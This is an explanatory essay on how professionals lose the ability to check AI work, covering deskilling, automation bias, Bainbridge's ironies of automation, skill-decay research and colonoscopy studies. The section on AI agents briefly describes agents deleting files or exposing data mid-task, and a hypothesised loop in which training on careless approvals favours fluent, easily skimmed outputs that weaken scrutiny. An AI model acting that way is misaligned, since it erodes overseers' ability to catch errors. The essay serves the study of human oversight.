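# How fast professionals lose the ability to check AI, and how that loss could be forecast

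## What checking an AI's work requires, and how the ability can be lost

Organisations that hand routine work to artificial intelligence (AI) usually keep people to check it. A radiologist confirms what the software found in a scan, an engineer approves code that a program wrote, and European law requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. These checks work only if the people doing them can recognise a mistake. Most of them learned to do so by doing the work that AI now does.

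Suppose a company maintains software that other businesses depend on. For two years an AI system has written most of the changes, and an automated analysis has marked the lines in each one that look doubtful. A reviewer reads the analysis, looks at the marked lines and approves the change. Then the analysis fails, or the work moves into a part of the software that it does not cover, and the changes keep coming. Company policy is that experienced staff will review them by hand. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, start from a similar case and ask what establishes that such staff can still recognise the relevant errors and will still be able to until help arrives. The reviewer's two years of approvals cannot establish this, because the reviewer had the analysis for every one of them.

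### What the reviewer needs

Checking ability is how well a person detects a specified kind of error in an AI's work without that AI's help. The kind of error matters because people differ in what they catch. For example, an engineer may spot a security hole immediately but miss a rounding mistake. Help includes any warning, confidence score or explanation the AI gives about its own output. Any measure of this ability must count false alarms as well as misses because, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect.

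Unaided performance, by contrast, is how well a person does the task when the AI or automation is switched off. For the software reviewer, that would mean writing the change. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between handover, where a person takes over from a system that has failed, and error detection, where a person decides whether to let the system's output stand. The two abilities surely overlap, but neither guarantees the other. Many readers can recognise a clumsy translation without being able to write a good one, and a fluent writer may miss an error in someone else's text.

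Unaided performance and checking ability need different tests. An AI-off test measures unaided performance directly, by having people work with the AI deliberately switched off. A test of checking ability requires seeded errors, which are known mistakes that a tester places in the work to see whether the checker finds them. A fall in unaided performance is some evidence of a fall in checking ability, but how much is an open question.

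Even a reviewer with full checking ability may fail to stop a bad change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight: the power to affect the system or its results, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce risk. Checking ability falls under knowledge, attention in the moment under self-control, and authority to intervene under power. The paper's example of a self-control problem is a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Rest can restore attention but not a lost skill. More training would not help a reviewer who sees the error but has a stop button that does not work, or an employer who routinely disregards objections.

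### Three routes of loss

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as the cumulative effect of clinicians leaving tasks to the AI, even though each choice may be reasonable. The paper also calls deskilling the most visible kind of loss, because an earlier good record exists for comparison, and in principle the simplest to repair, because the remedy is to bring back the missing practice. But the loss is visible only if someone tests people without the AI, since assisted work can stay excellent while the underlying skill declines. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, therefore proposes measuring clinicians' later performance without AI separately from their performance with it.

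Failure to form skill happens when a beginner never acquires a skill because AI did the work from which people learn it. Medical writers call this never-skilling. A before-and-after comparison will not reveal the gap, because the beginner has no earlier, better score to compare against. A comparison with people who trained before the AI arrived might reveal it, as long as those people are still working. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary, also describes mis-skilling, in which the learner picks up flawed reasoning by accepting incorrect AI output. A checker who learned from the AI what a good answer looks like will tend to miss the errors that the AI tends to make.

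Finally, an organisation can lose all of its checking skill even if no individual loses any, because experts retire or change jobs, and an organisation that has stopped hiring beginners is not training anyone to replace them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has said that it hires more people with long experience than before because the returns on intuition have grown, and The Decoder's *Returns on intuition* describes companies skipping entry-level hires for the same reason. A remark from one firm is weak evidence about an industry, but it does show why the policy can look sound for years. Hiring experienced staff improves a firm's ability to check AI now, while the group from which later experienced staff would come gets smaller.

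### Automation bias

A reviewer whose skills are intact can also approve a bad change, even on the first day with a new tool. Automation bias can cause this in two ways, which Greengrass calls by their usual names, commission and omission. In commission, a person accepts a machine's incorrect advice over the correct judgement they would have made alone. In omission, they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it.

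When a reviewer approves a faulty change, the approval alone doesn't show whether the cause was bias toward the AI's verdict or lost skill. A tester can distinguish the two by giving the reviewer a set of changes with planted errors and a reassuring verdict from the AI, then a comparable set without the verdict. A reviewer who finds the errors only when the verdict is absent has the skill but defers to the AI. One who misses them in both sets lacks the skill, at least for errors of that kind. The remedy depends on the result, because more practice at the task will do little for a reviewer who already does it well but defers to the AI.

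Automation bias and deskilling are distinct, but *AI as Teammate* attributes deskilling to repeated automation bias, because a clinician who accepts the AI's output without checking it gets no practice from that case.

### Bainbridge's argument

The reasoning behind these worries is older than current AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set it out for industrial control rooms, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it does not work correctly.

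Taking over a process requires skill that depends on use. An operator who has only watched for a long time loses the fine timing of manual control, and may set the process swinging around its target after stepping in. The operator then struggles to tell whether the original fault or clumsy control is causing the swings. Knowledge also fades, since people quickly recall what they use often. They come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens, and mostly do not retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. But operators are asked to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

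Bainbridge argues that supervising an automated process is difficult even if the operator only has to watch it and telephone someone more experienced when something goes wrong. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the process, and somebody then has to notice when the alarms are broken. The more experienced person will also be out of practice if they have not been working the process either.

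To see that a process is going wrong, a person must know what it should be doing at that stage. Operators used to get much of this knowledge from running the process, and monitoring uses the knowledge but does not refresh it. Special training or special displays can supply some of it, but a computer may still weigh more variables, faster, than any person can follow. The monitor then cannot retrace the computer's decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", since if the company installed it because human judgement was inadequate for the job, it is unclear what the monitor's verdict could be based on.

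The first generation of monitors conceals the problem because they are former manual operators. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated systems are "riding on their skills", which later generations will not have. The proposed remedies are a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training people.

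Several of the difficulties Bainbridge describes come from the time pressure of running a plant whose state keeps changing, and these don't apply to a person who reads AI output at a desk. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant's state. A code change or a translated page doesn't change while someone checks it, and Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. The argument about knowledge still applies, because it assumes only that checkers rely on what they learned by doing the work, and that such learning fades or never forms once the work is gone. Researchers can test both assumptions, and the answer may well differ between professions.

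### AI agents

AI agents restore much of the time pressure. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own actions, such as editing files or running other programs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to the people who supervise agents. They argue that somebody has to judge the steps as they happen, not just read the finished output, because the agent may delete a file or expose private data along the way. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done, and the agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. As the agent keeps asking for permission, the user stops paying close attention to what they are approving. The user also has fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge of the subject.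 The paper's authors conclude that overseeing agents erodes people's ability to do it, and that automation leaves people least prepared for the cases that most need them, which are rare and demand deep familiarity.

The slogan covers tiredness, deference and lost skill, which behave differently. It also slightly misidentifies the cause. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the damage comes more from no longer doing the work than from overseeing it, so a person who supervised an agent on some days and did the same work by hand on others might keep the skill. The remedies proposed by Mitchell and colleagues fit this reading. They want overseers to perform the underlying task regularly without AI, and to rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it.

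Mitchell and colleagues go beyond Bainbridge by suggesting that poor oversight could also change the machine. The control systems of 1983 did not learn from careless operators, but developers now commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and a tired or out-of-practice overseer may approve whatever reads fluently. If developers count such approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which weaken scrutiny further. Overseers' skills would then decline while errors became harder to find. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and it depends on developers failing to audit approvals against a better measure.

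One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This shows that supervision is hard, but it is less relevant to the decay of skills, since someone could adapt very well to supervising and still forget how to do the work. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Their reply to this bears directly on the ability to check, because an explanation may itself be wrong, and noticing that takes the same judgement that checking the work requires.

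They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. That warning was about relieving boredom, which requires a steady supply of failures. A test needs only an occasional batch of errors, and the organisation can tell reviewers afterwards which ones it planted.

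### The competence window

None of these arguments establishes how fast people lose the ability to check AI. An organisation that relies on human checking needs to know how long it can keep doing so. This period, the competence window, lasts as long as enough people can still check AI work to a stated standard. For example, the standard might be that reviewers catch nine in ten security faults and wrongly block no more than one in twenty sound changes.

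A group of professionals can check an AI's work only as long as enough of its members have the ability the task requires. The group's ability falls as skills fade and experts leave, and rises with practice, training and recruitment. The ability required depends on the standard applied, the kind of work the AI now does, and what other evidence the reviewer has, such as routine tests or a second, independent check.

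A window can therefore close even if nobody has forgotten anything. A reviewer who could judge the short pieces of code an AI wrote two years ago may be unable to judge its redesign of a whole system today. A lower error rate does not necessarily reduce the demand on reviewers, because the remaining errors may be the hardest to see. Demand can also fall. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little or no human ability on hand if it can safely delay its decisions, tolerate more false alarms or bring in outside experts in time.

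Where those escapes are missing, timing matters because it takes time to train a competent checker. A reserve is checking ability beyond what is needed now, kept so that enough remains until new training takes effect. The reserve must be larger if ability fades faster or training takes longer. If the software company starts retraining its reviewers only when the analysis fails, it has no reserve. Until the first reviewers are ready, it must either pause the changes or rely on whatever its existing staff can still catch.

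## How fast unused skills fade

Since the early 1900s, psychologists have studied how unused skills fade, mostly in studies that didn't involve AI. Their subjects learned to type, juggle, resuscitate a patient or take apart a machine gun, stopped practicing for weeks or months, and then took a test. A forecaster can use the results to set a starting rate of skill loss, then raise or lower it based on evidence from a particular profession.

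### Loss per month of disuse

Studies score different tasks in different ways, so combining their results requires a common unit. The usual one is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose a newly trained group averages 70 points on a test and about two-thirds of its members score between 60 and 80. The standard deviation is then about 10 points, so a loss of one standard deviation would lower the average to 60. Someone whose score fell from 70 to 60 would do worse than about 84% of people who had just finished training.

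Arthur and colleagues made the best-known estimate in 1998 with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that pooled 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of well over one standard deviation after more than a year without use (1.40 in Tatel's text, 1.27 in a table of the same results). The losses in between do not rise steadily. The table lists 1.52 for the second week, 0.65 for one to three months and 1.03 for six months to a year. The results for each interval come from different studies, so the unevenness probably reflects the mix of tasks more than the course of forgetting. About half of the results came from intervals of a week or less, and only 2% from intervals of more than a year.

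The newer estimate rests on far more evidence. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports and treats time as a continuous quantity. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month in studies that measured accuracy, and by 0.06 in those that measured speed or a mixture of the two. People who did not use a skill lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

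The monthly rate understates the total loss. In Tatel's dissertation, which covers almost the same data, the fitted line for accuracy starts at a loss of 0.25 standard deviations, before any time has passed. The loss reaches 0.72 at six months, 1.18 at one year and 2.12 at two years.

Both meta-analyses found a loss of roughly one standard deviation after six months to a year, but they differ widely over the first few days. Tatel applied Arthur and colleagues' 1998 method to studies from 1998 or earlier, but kept only physical skills, and found a loss of 0.13 standard deviations in accuracy within a week. Arthur and colleagues had found a loss of about 1.01. Tatel attributes the difference to the earlier review's inclusion of tasks that people forget quickly, such as memorising nonsense syllables. Beyond a year, Tatel found the larger loss, 2.51 against 1.27, but those figures rest on only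 seven and three results respectively.

Tatel counts only skills that end in a physical action, which excludes visual search and recognition tests, the tasks closest to looking over a scan or reading someone else's code. Arthur and colleagues included such tasks and found that cognitive skills faded more than physical ones. Checking ability may therefore fade faster than 0.08 per month. But the studies measure loss from the end of training, and a specialist with twenty years of daily practice may keep a skill much longer than someone who has just finished a course. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

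### Which tasks fade fastest

People lose more accuracy than speed when they stop using a skill. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.02 standard deviations on accuracy measures and 0.33 on speed measures. They suggested that learners reach their best accuracy early in training, which gives them an illusion of mastery. For a checker, losing more accuracy than speed is worse than the reverse, because someone who still works quickly may look competent.

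People lose skill faster on tasks made up for the laboratory than on real ones. The difference was tiny in 1998 (0.98 against 0.93), but Tatel found a clear difference in the monthly rate at which accuracy declined. The evidence on difficulty is less settled. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace training, links greater loss to heavier cognitive demands and to closed-loop tasks, which follow fixed steps to a definite end, such as a pre-flight check. Tatel found that people retained complex physical tasks slightly better than simple ones, though only four of the nine statistical tests were significant. Both findings could be true, because a physical task can be complex without requiring much thought.

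Occasional practice slows skill loss considerably. Tatel found that accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations less per month when people had some chance to perform the task during the gap. The average loss was 0.08 standard deviations per month.

In Tatel's data, the length of the gap alone accounted for only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% of the variation between speed results. In more than a quarter of all the results, people did better after the gap than before it. Many of those gaps were short, and the test may have continued the training. Tatel also suspects that some subjects relearned the task during the test, traded speed for accuracy or practised without the researchers' knowledge. If so, the true losses are larger than the averages. A forecast based only on the fact that a reviewer has not worked by hand for a year should therefore have a wide margin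 of error.

### The shape of the curve

A fixed monthly loss implies a straight-line decline, which cannot continue forever because nobody can lose more skill than they have. Tatel also tried curves but kept the line, because the curves fitted the speed and mixed results no better, and the curve for accuracy showed skill recovering at some point without practice, which makes no sense. The line starts at a loss of 0.25, which suggests that part of the fall comes very early.

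Three shapes are plausible. In exponential decay, a person loses the same fraction of the remaining skill every month. Under a power law, that fraction shrinks as time passes. In the third pattern, part of the skill goes quickly and the rest stays, so the curve drops early and then runs level. Suppose three people each keep 80% of a skill after one month without practice, and each follows a different curve:

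| Months without practice | Exponential | Power law | Early drop, then plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 64% | 71% |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 70% |
| 12 | 7% | 44% | 70% |

These columns use the formulas 0.8^t, (1 + t)^−0.322 and 0.7 + 0.3 × (1/3)^t, where t is the number of months. If the job requires 60% of the original skill, the first person falls below the standard after a little over two months, the second after about four, and the third never. All three retain 80% of their skill at one month, so a test then could not show which curve each person follows, yet the competence window depends almost entirely on the curve.

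According to a review by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), researchers commonly accept the power law because it fits a wide range of data, but most of those data come from memory tests rather than complex work. A good fit can also be misleading. If half of a group forgets quickly and half slowly, each member following an exponential curve, the group's average will fall fast and then slow down, much as a power law does. Researchers who corrected for this still found that the power law fitted best, but another reanalysis, of 205 data sets, found that two other curves fitted equally well.

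Testing the same people more times over a longer period would help identify the curve, but each test also gives them practice, which slows the loss it is meant to measure. Tatel therefore suggests testing separate groups, for example one a month after training and another at six months.

### Relearning

People regain a skill faster than they first acquired it. In one of the early studies that Tatel describes, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days. Another experimenter went back to the typewriter after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. In this early work, subjects usually performed below their old standard at first after a break, but they needed less practice to regain it than they had needed to reach it.

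The likely reason is that some memory of a skill can survive even when a person fails to perform it. One theory of skill loss is that the memory weakens with disuse, and another is that later learning interferes with retrieving it. Under either theory, what remains may be too weak or too hard to retrieve for a good performance, and practice only has to strengthen it. DSTO's model of memory also predicts that a relearned skill fades more slowly than it did the first time, and the review found some limited evidence for this.

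Fast relearning reduces the reserve an organisation needs if it can wait while people regain the skill. Tatel compares riding a bicycle after many years, where an early wobble does little harm, with resuscitation, where the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. A checker who regains the skill by the twentieth case may have missed errors in the first nineteen. Fast relearning also does not help beginners who never learned the skill.

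### The US Army's forecasting method

In the early 1980s the US Army needed to know which skills its soldiers would soon lose. It could not retrain everyone on everything, or test large numbers of soldiers on every task to measure how fast each skill faded. *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) reports on a method that predicts the loss from features of the task alone. The instructions for using it are in a companion volume, *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985).

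Someone who knows the task answers up to ten questions about it. The questions cover the number of steps, whether the steps follow a set order, whether the work itself shows that a step has gone wrong, any time limit, and the quality of any printed instructions. They also cover how much thought and motor skill the task takes, how many facts the soldier must remember, and how hard those are to remember. Each answer adds points, and a higher total means slower forgetting. For example, a task with one step gets 25 points for its length, one with more than ten steps gets none, and an excellent set of printed instructions adds 56.

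The total is then used to predict the percentage of a unit that should still be able to do the task. For a total score S and a gap of w weeks, the prediction is 100 × ((S − 80) / 100)^(w/8). For a task that scores 140, the predicted share is 60% after eight weeks and 36% (0.6 × 0.6) after 16 weeks, which matches the example in the manual. The predicted percentage falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the task.

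Rose and colleagues fitted the points to the two-month results for 54 infantry and basic-training tasks. They then trained about 140 artillery soldiers on 22 other tasks and tested them at two-month intervals. The last column below shows the correlation between predicted and actual results across the tasks, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Months after training | Predicted share able to do the task | Actual share | Correlation |
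|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 75% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 53% | 60% | 0.61 |
| 6 | 41% | 79% | 0.71 |

The method ranked tasks well, especially at two months, though the correlation of about 0.90 in the executive summary applies only to that first test. It did badly at forecasting how many soldiers would still be competent at six months, with a prediction 38 percentage points too low. The trial was partly to blame. The soldiers took part in exercises and training between tests, and some had already taken the same tests once or twice, so the six-month result does not measure pure disuse. But Rose and colleagues had also chosen the shape of their curve by comparing candidates with these same soldiers' results at two and four months. That left the six-month test as the only independent check on the curve, and the soldiers' practice made it unreliable.

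A simpler measure, the share of soldiers who got a task right at the first attempt in training, predicted later performance about as well as the ratings. Its correlations with later performance were 0.80, 0.64 and 0.75, slightly better than the ratings at four and six months. Rose and colleagues still preferred the ratings because someone who knows the task can produce them without field tests.

DSTO criticises the method for lacking validation and for not accounting for how well people first learned the task. The method would also be hard to apply to checking AI. Reviewing code by hand involves many steps in no fixed order, complex thought and many technical facts, and no printed instructions cover the task. Even with full marks for having no time limit, it would probably score less than the 80 points that the formula subtracts, so the formula would give no usable prediction. The approach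 might still work with new questions and new data, because an expert can rate in advance the features that make an error hard to recognise.

### Reduced effort and lost skill

These estimates all deal with weeks, months or years, but *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reported a fall in unaided performance after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI. The researchers ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants, of whom they analysed 1,058. Some participants worked through a set of problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, and the rest worked without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems.

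In the first experiment, on fractions, participants who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. This comparison was flawed because the AI had helped weak participants solve enough of the earlier problems to avoid being excluded. The AI group may therefore have kept more people who were poor at fractions. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was introduced. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

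Later performance seemed to depend on what people had asked the AI for. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison does not show that the type of use caused the difference.

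Reduced effort explains these results better than forgetting does. Adults who learned fractions at school do not forget them in a quarter of an hour, and the gaps ranged from 0.20 to 0.45 standard deviations, while Tatel's reanalysis found a loss in accuracy of only 0.13 within a week. Participants received the same pay whether or not they answered correctly, and someone who has just been given a dozen answers may not feel like working out the thirteenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder.

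Reduced effort may not explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest consists of wrong answers, which might come from hurried work or from missed practice. The control group had just worked through a series of similar problems by hand and, in the fraction experiments at least, had seen the correct solution after each mistake. If missed practice is the cause, the AI group failed to improve rather than forgetting anything.

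A forecaster has to separate effort from skill because the two change at different speeds. The drop in these experiments should not be treated as a rate of skill decay, since at that rate people would lose all command of fractions by the end of the day. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Reduced effort may disappear after a night's sleep, or as soon as mistakes have consequences. It may also return every working day, in which case the person practises less and the skill itself begins to fade.

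An AI-off test can be designed to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. One group of reviewers could take it right after a session with the AI, and another after a break of a day or two. Some reviewers in each group could be rewarded for correct answers. A reward or a rest can restore effort, but neither can restore a rule the reviewer has forgotten. Without such a comparison, a low score might reflect either lost skill or reduced effort. The same doubt applies to the fall in polyp detection that one study reported after three months of AI use in colonoscopy.

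### Accountants without their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm that had relied for years on software to handle its fixed-asset accounts. Fixed assets are long-lived property such as buildings and machines, whose cost accountants spread over many years. When the firm replaced the software with a less automated system during a major reorganisation, its accountants found that they could not do this accounting. Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, which draws on an interview with Rinta-Kahila, reports that this caused major problems for clients.

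Reduced effort is unlikely to explain this, because the accountants had clients waiting and were responsible for the result. They didn't understand the work that the software had done for them. One told the researchers that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Some staff may never have learned the process by hand, in which case the firm's problem was partly that they had never acquired the skill.

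Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the software, they and their managers grew complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, made less effort to maintain their own competence and stopped judging its output carefully. Each of these changes weakened their understanding, which made them more dependent on the software. Their ability to check the work therefore faded along with their ability to do it, and the accountants and managers did not necessarily notice while the software was running.

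The firm and its staff did recover. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the case, examines how employees and the company coped and got the work going again. A single case cannot establish a rate of loss, and this firm had no earlier measurement to compare with because it discovered the problem only after the software was gone. If staff had occasionally prepared a month of fixed-asset accounts by hand, the firm would have had that measurement and would have found the gap while the old software could still do the work.

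## Colonoscopy: three studies with different answers

Unlike the accounting firm, many hospitals have a record of how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, because they track how often each doctor finds a precancerous growth. Researchers could therefore compare doctors' unaided results from before and after hospitals began using AI that points out these growths. A Polish group found a clear fall in unaided detection within three months. A Japanese group found no decline over three years, and a Norwegian group found no significant change after taking the AI away.

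### The task and the detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while watching a screen for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless removed. Doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026). Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) write in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors miss polyps either because the polyps never come into view or because the doctors don't recognise them on the screen.

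The AI helps only with polyps that are on the screen. It draws a box around anything that resembles one in real time, and the doctor decides whether to act. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. The additional adenomas are mostly tiny. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), a randomised trial, doctors with and without AI found similar numbers of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones.

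The percentages in that pooled analysis are adenoma detection rates, the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines recommend at least 25%, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy that found no cancer. But the rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor, and nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. Finding one of a patient's four adenomas also raises the rate as much as finding all four.

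The detection rate with the AI off measures how well doctors find polyps unaided. A test of checking ability would count how often they find polyps the AI missed and dismiss boxes it drew by mistake. The two skills are probably closer in colonoscopy than in most work, because finding a polyp the AI missed takes the same search as finding one without AI.

### A fall within three months

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) reports the Polish result. Four Polish centres installed the AI in November and December 2021 for a randomised trial of cancer screening. The equipment automatically turned the AI on for all patients on some days and off for all patients on others, so the researchers could study colonoscopies performed without AI by doctors who used it on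 other days.

They compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out screening patients. They also left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5.

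Budzyń and colleagues also report an odds ratio, which is useful for comparing studies that start from different rates. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of colonoscopies that found one divided by the number that didn't. The odds were 226 to 569 before, or about 0.40, and 145 to 503 after, or about 0.29. The ratio of the two is 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. After adjustment for differences between the doctors and between the patients, the ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

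Other measures fell less or not at all. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that chance could explain. Advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If the doctors were missing more adenomas, the missed ones were probably mostly small.

The researchers told a medical news service that they had not expected such a large and consistent drop, according to The Hospitalist. Omer Ahmad of University College London called the result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. His comment, published in the same journal as the study, is quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*

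Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the fall, because the doctors performed 47% of the later colonoscopies without AI, far more than the occasional practice that slowed skill loss in Tatel's data. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months and suggested that the doctors may have changed their habits.

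Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on the AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. In support, they cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the AI to draw a box might keep waiting when it is off. The experiment did not test this, because it recorded what doctors did while using the AI, not how they searched without it after getting used to it.

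### What else changed that winter

All four centres installed the AI within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison centre without it. Something else that changed between autumn and winter could therefore have lowered the detection rate.

One problem with comparing the periods before and after AI was installed is that the patients changed. Chance decided whether a patient came on an AI day, but not which period they came in. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the detection rate fell even though the later group had more men (45% against 38%), which should raise it. The later group also had a slightly lower median age (59 against 62), which should lower it. When they adjusted for sex, age and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds ratio barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. But they adjusted for age only as under or over 60, and in 37% of cases they did not know why the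 patient had come. Zhou thinks some distortion probably remains, and notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors find fewer polyps when they hurry the withdrawal.

A larger disruption began on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the rest of the year. The centres used the free capacity for diagnostic patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. Osmani suggested that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. That is possible, but both totals exclude screening patients, so part of the increase only replaced screening work. The change in patients may matter more, because people who had waited months for a colonoscopy may have had less urgent symptoms and could have had either fewer or more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues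 list the suspension as a possible confounding factor, meaning that it could have caused some of the fall they attribute to AI.

The centres also differed widely. In the table below, each later count is the centre's total, as given by Budzyń and colleagues, minus the earlier count.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, on days without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
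| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |

Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues offer two explanations. Centres with low rates may have had less room to fall, or the pattern may reflect regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period has probably had some good luck, and its next rate will tend to be closer to its usual one. Regression to the mean explains the pattern better than it explains the overall fall. If chance alone had caused the fall, the rates at the two low-scoring centres should have risen, but neither rose. Still, the result depends heavily on Centre 3. In the other three centres, the rate fell by 4.5 percentage points, from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the confidence interval just includes zero.

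On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies, or 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved before the AI arrived. According to Budzyń and colleagues, a randomised trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed since the autumn, the rate on AI days should have been about 34%. Even if the device had no effect in everyday use, as some studies of routine practice suggest, the rate should have stayed near 28%. The shortfall from 28.4% could be chance, but more likely something lowered detection on days with and without AI.

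A different mix of patients or a rushed schedule would produce this result. So would doctors becoming less careful in ways that a box on the screen cannot correct, such as withdrawing the camera too quickly. Mere dependence on the boxes explains the result less well, because dependent doctors should have done well whenever the boxes were there.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, saying that AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% only because the doctors had become worse without it. They suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI for the same reason, if the doctors in the comparison groups also used AI at other times. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking in each trial whether those doctors had used AI.

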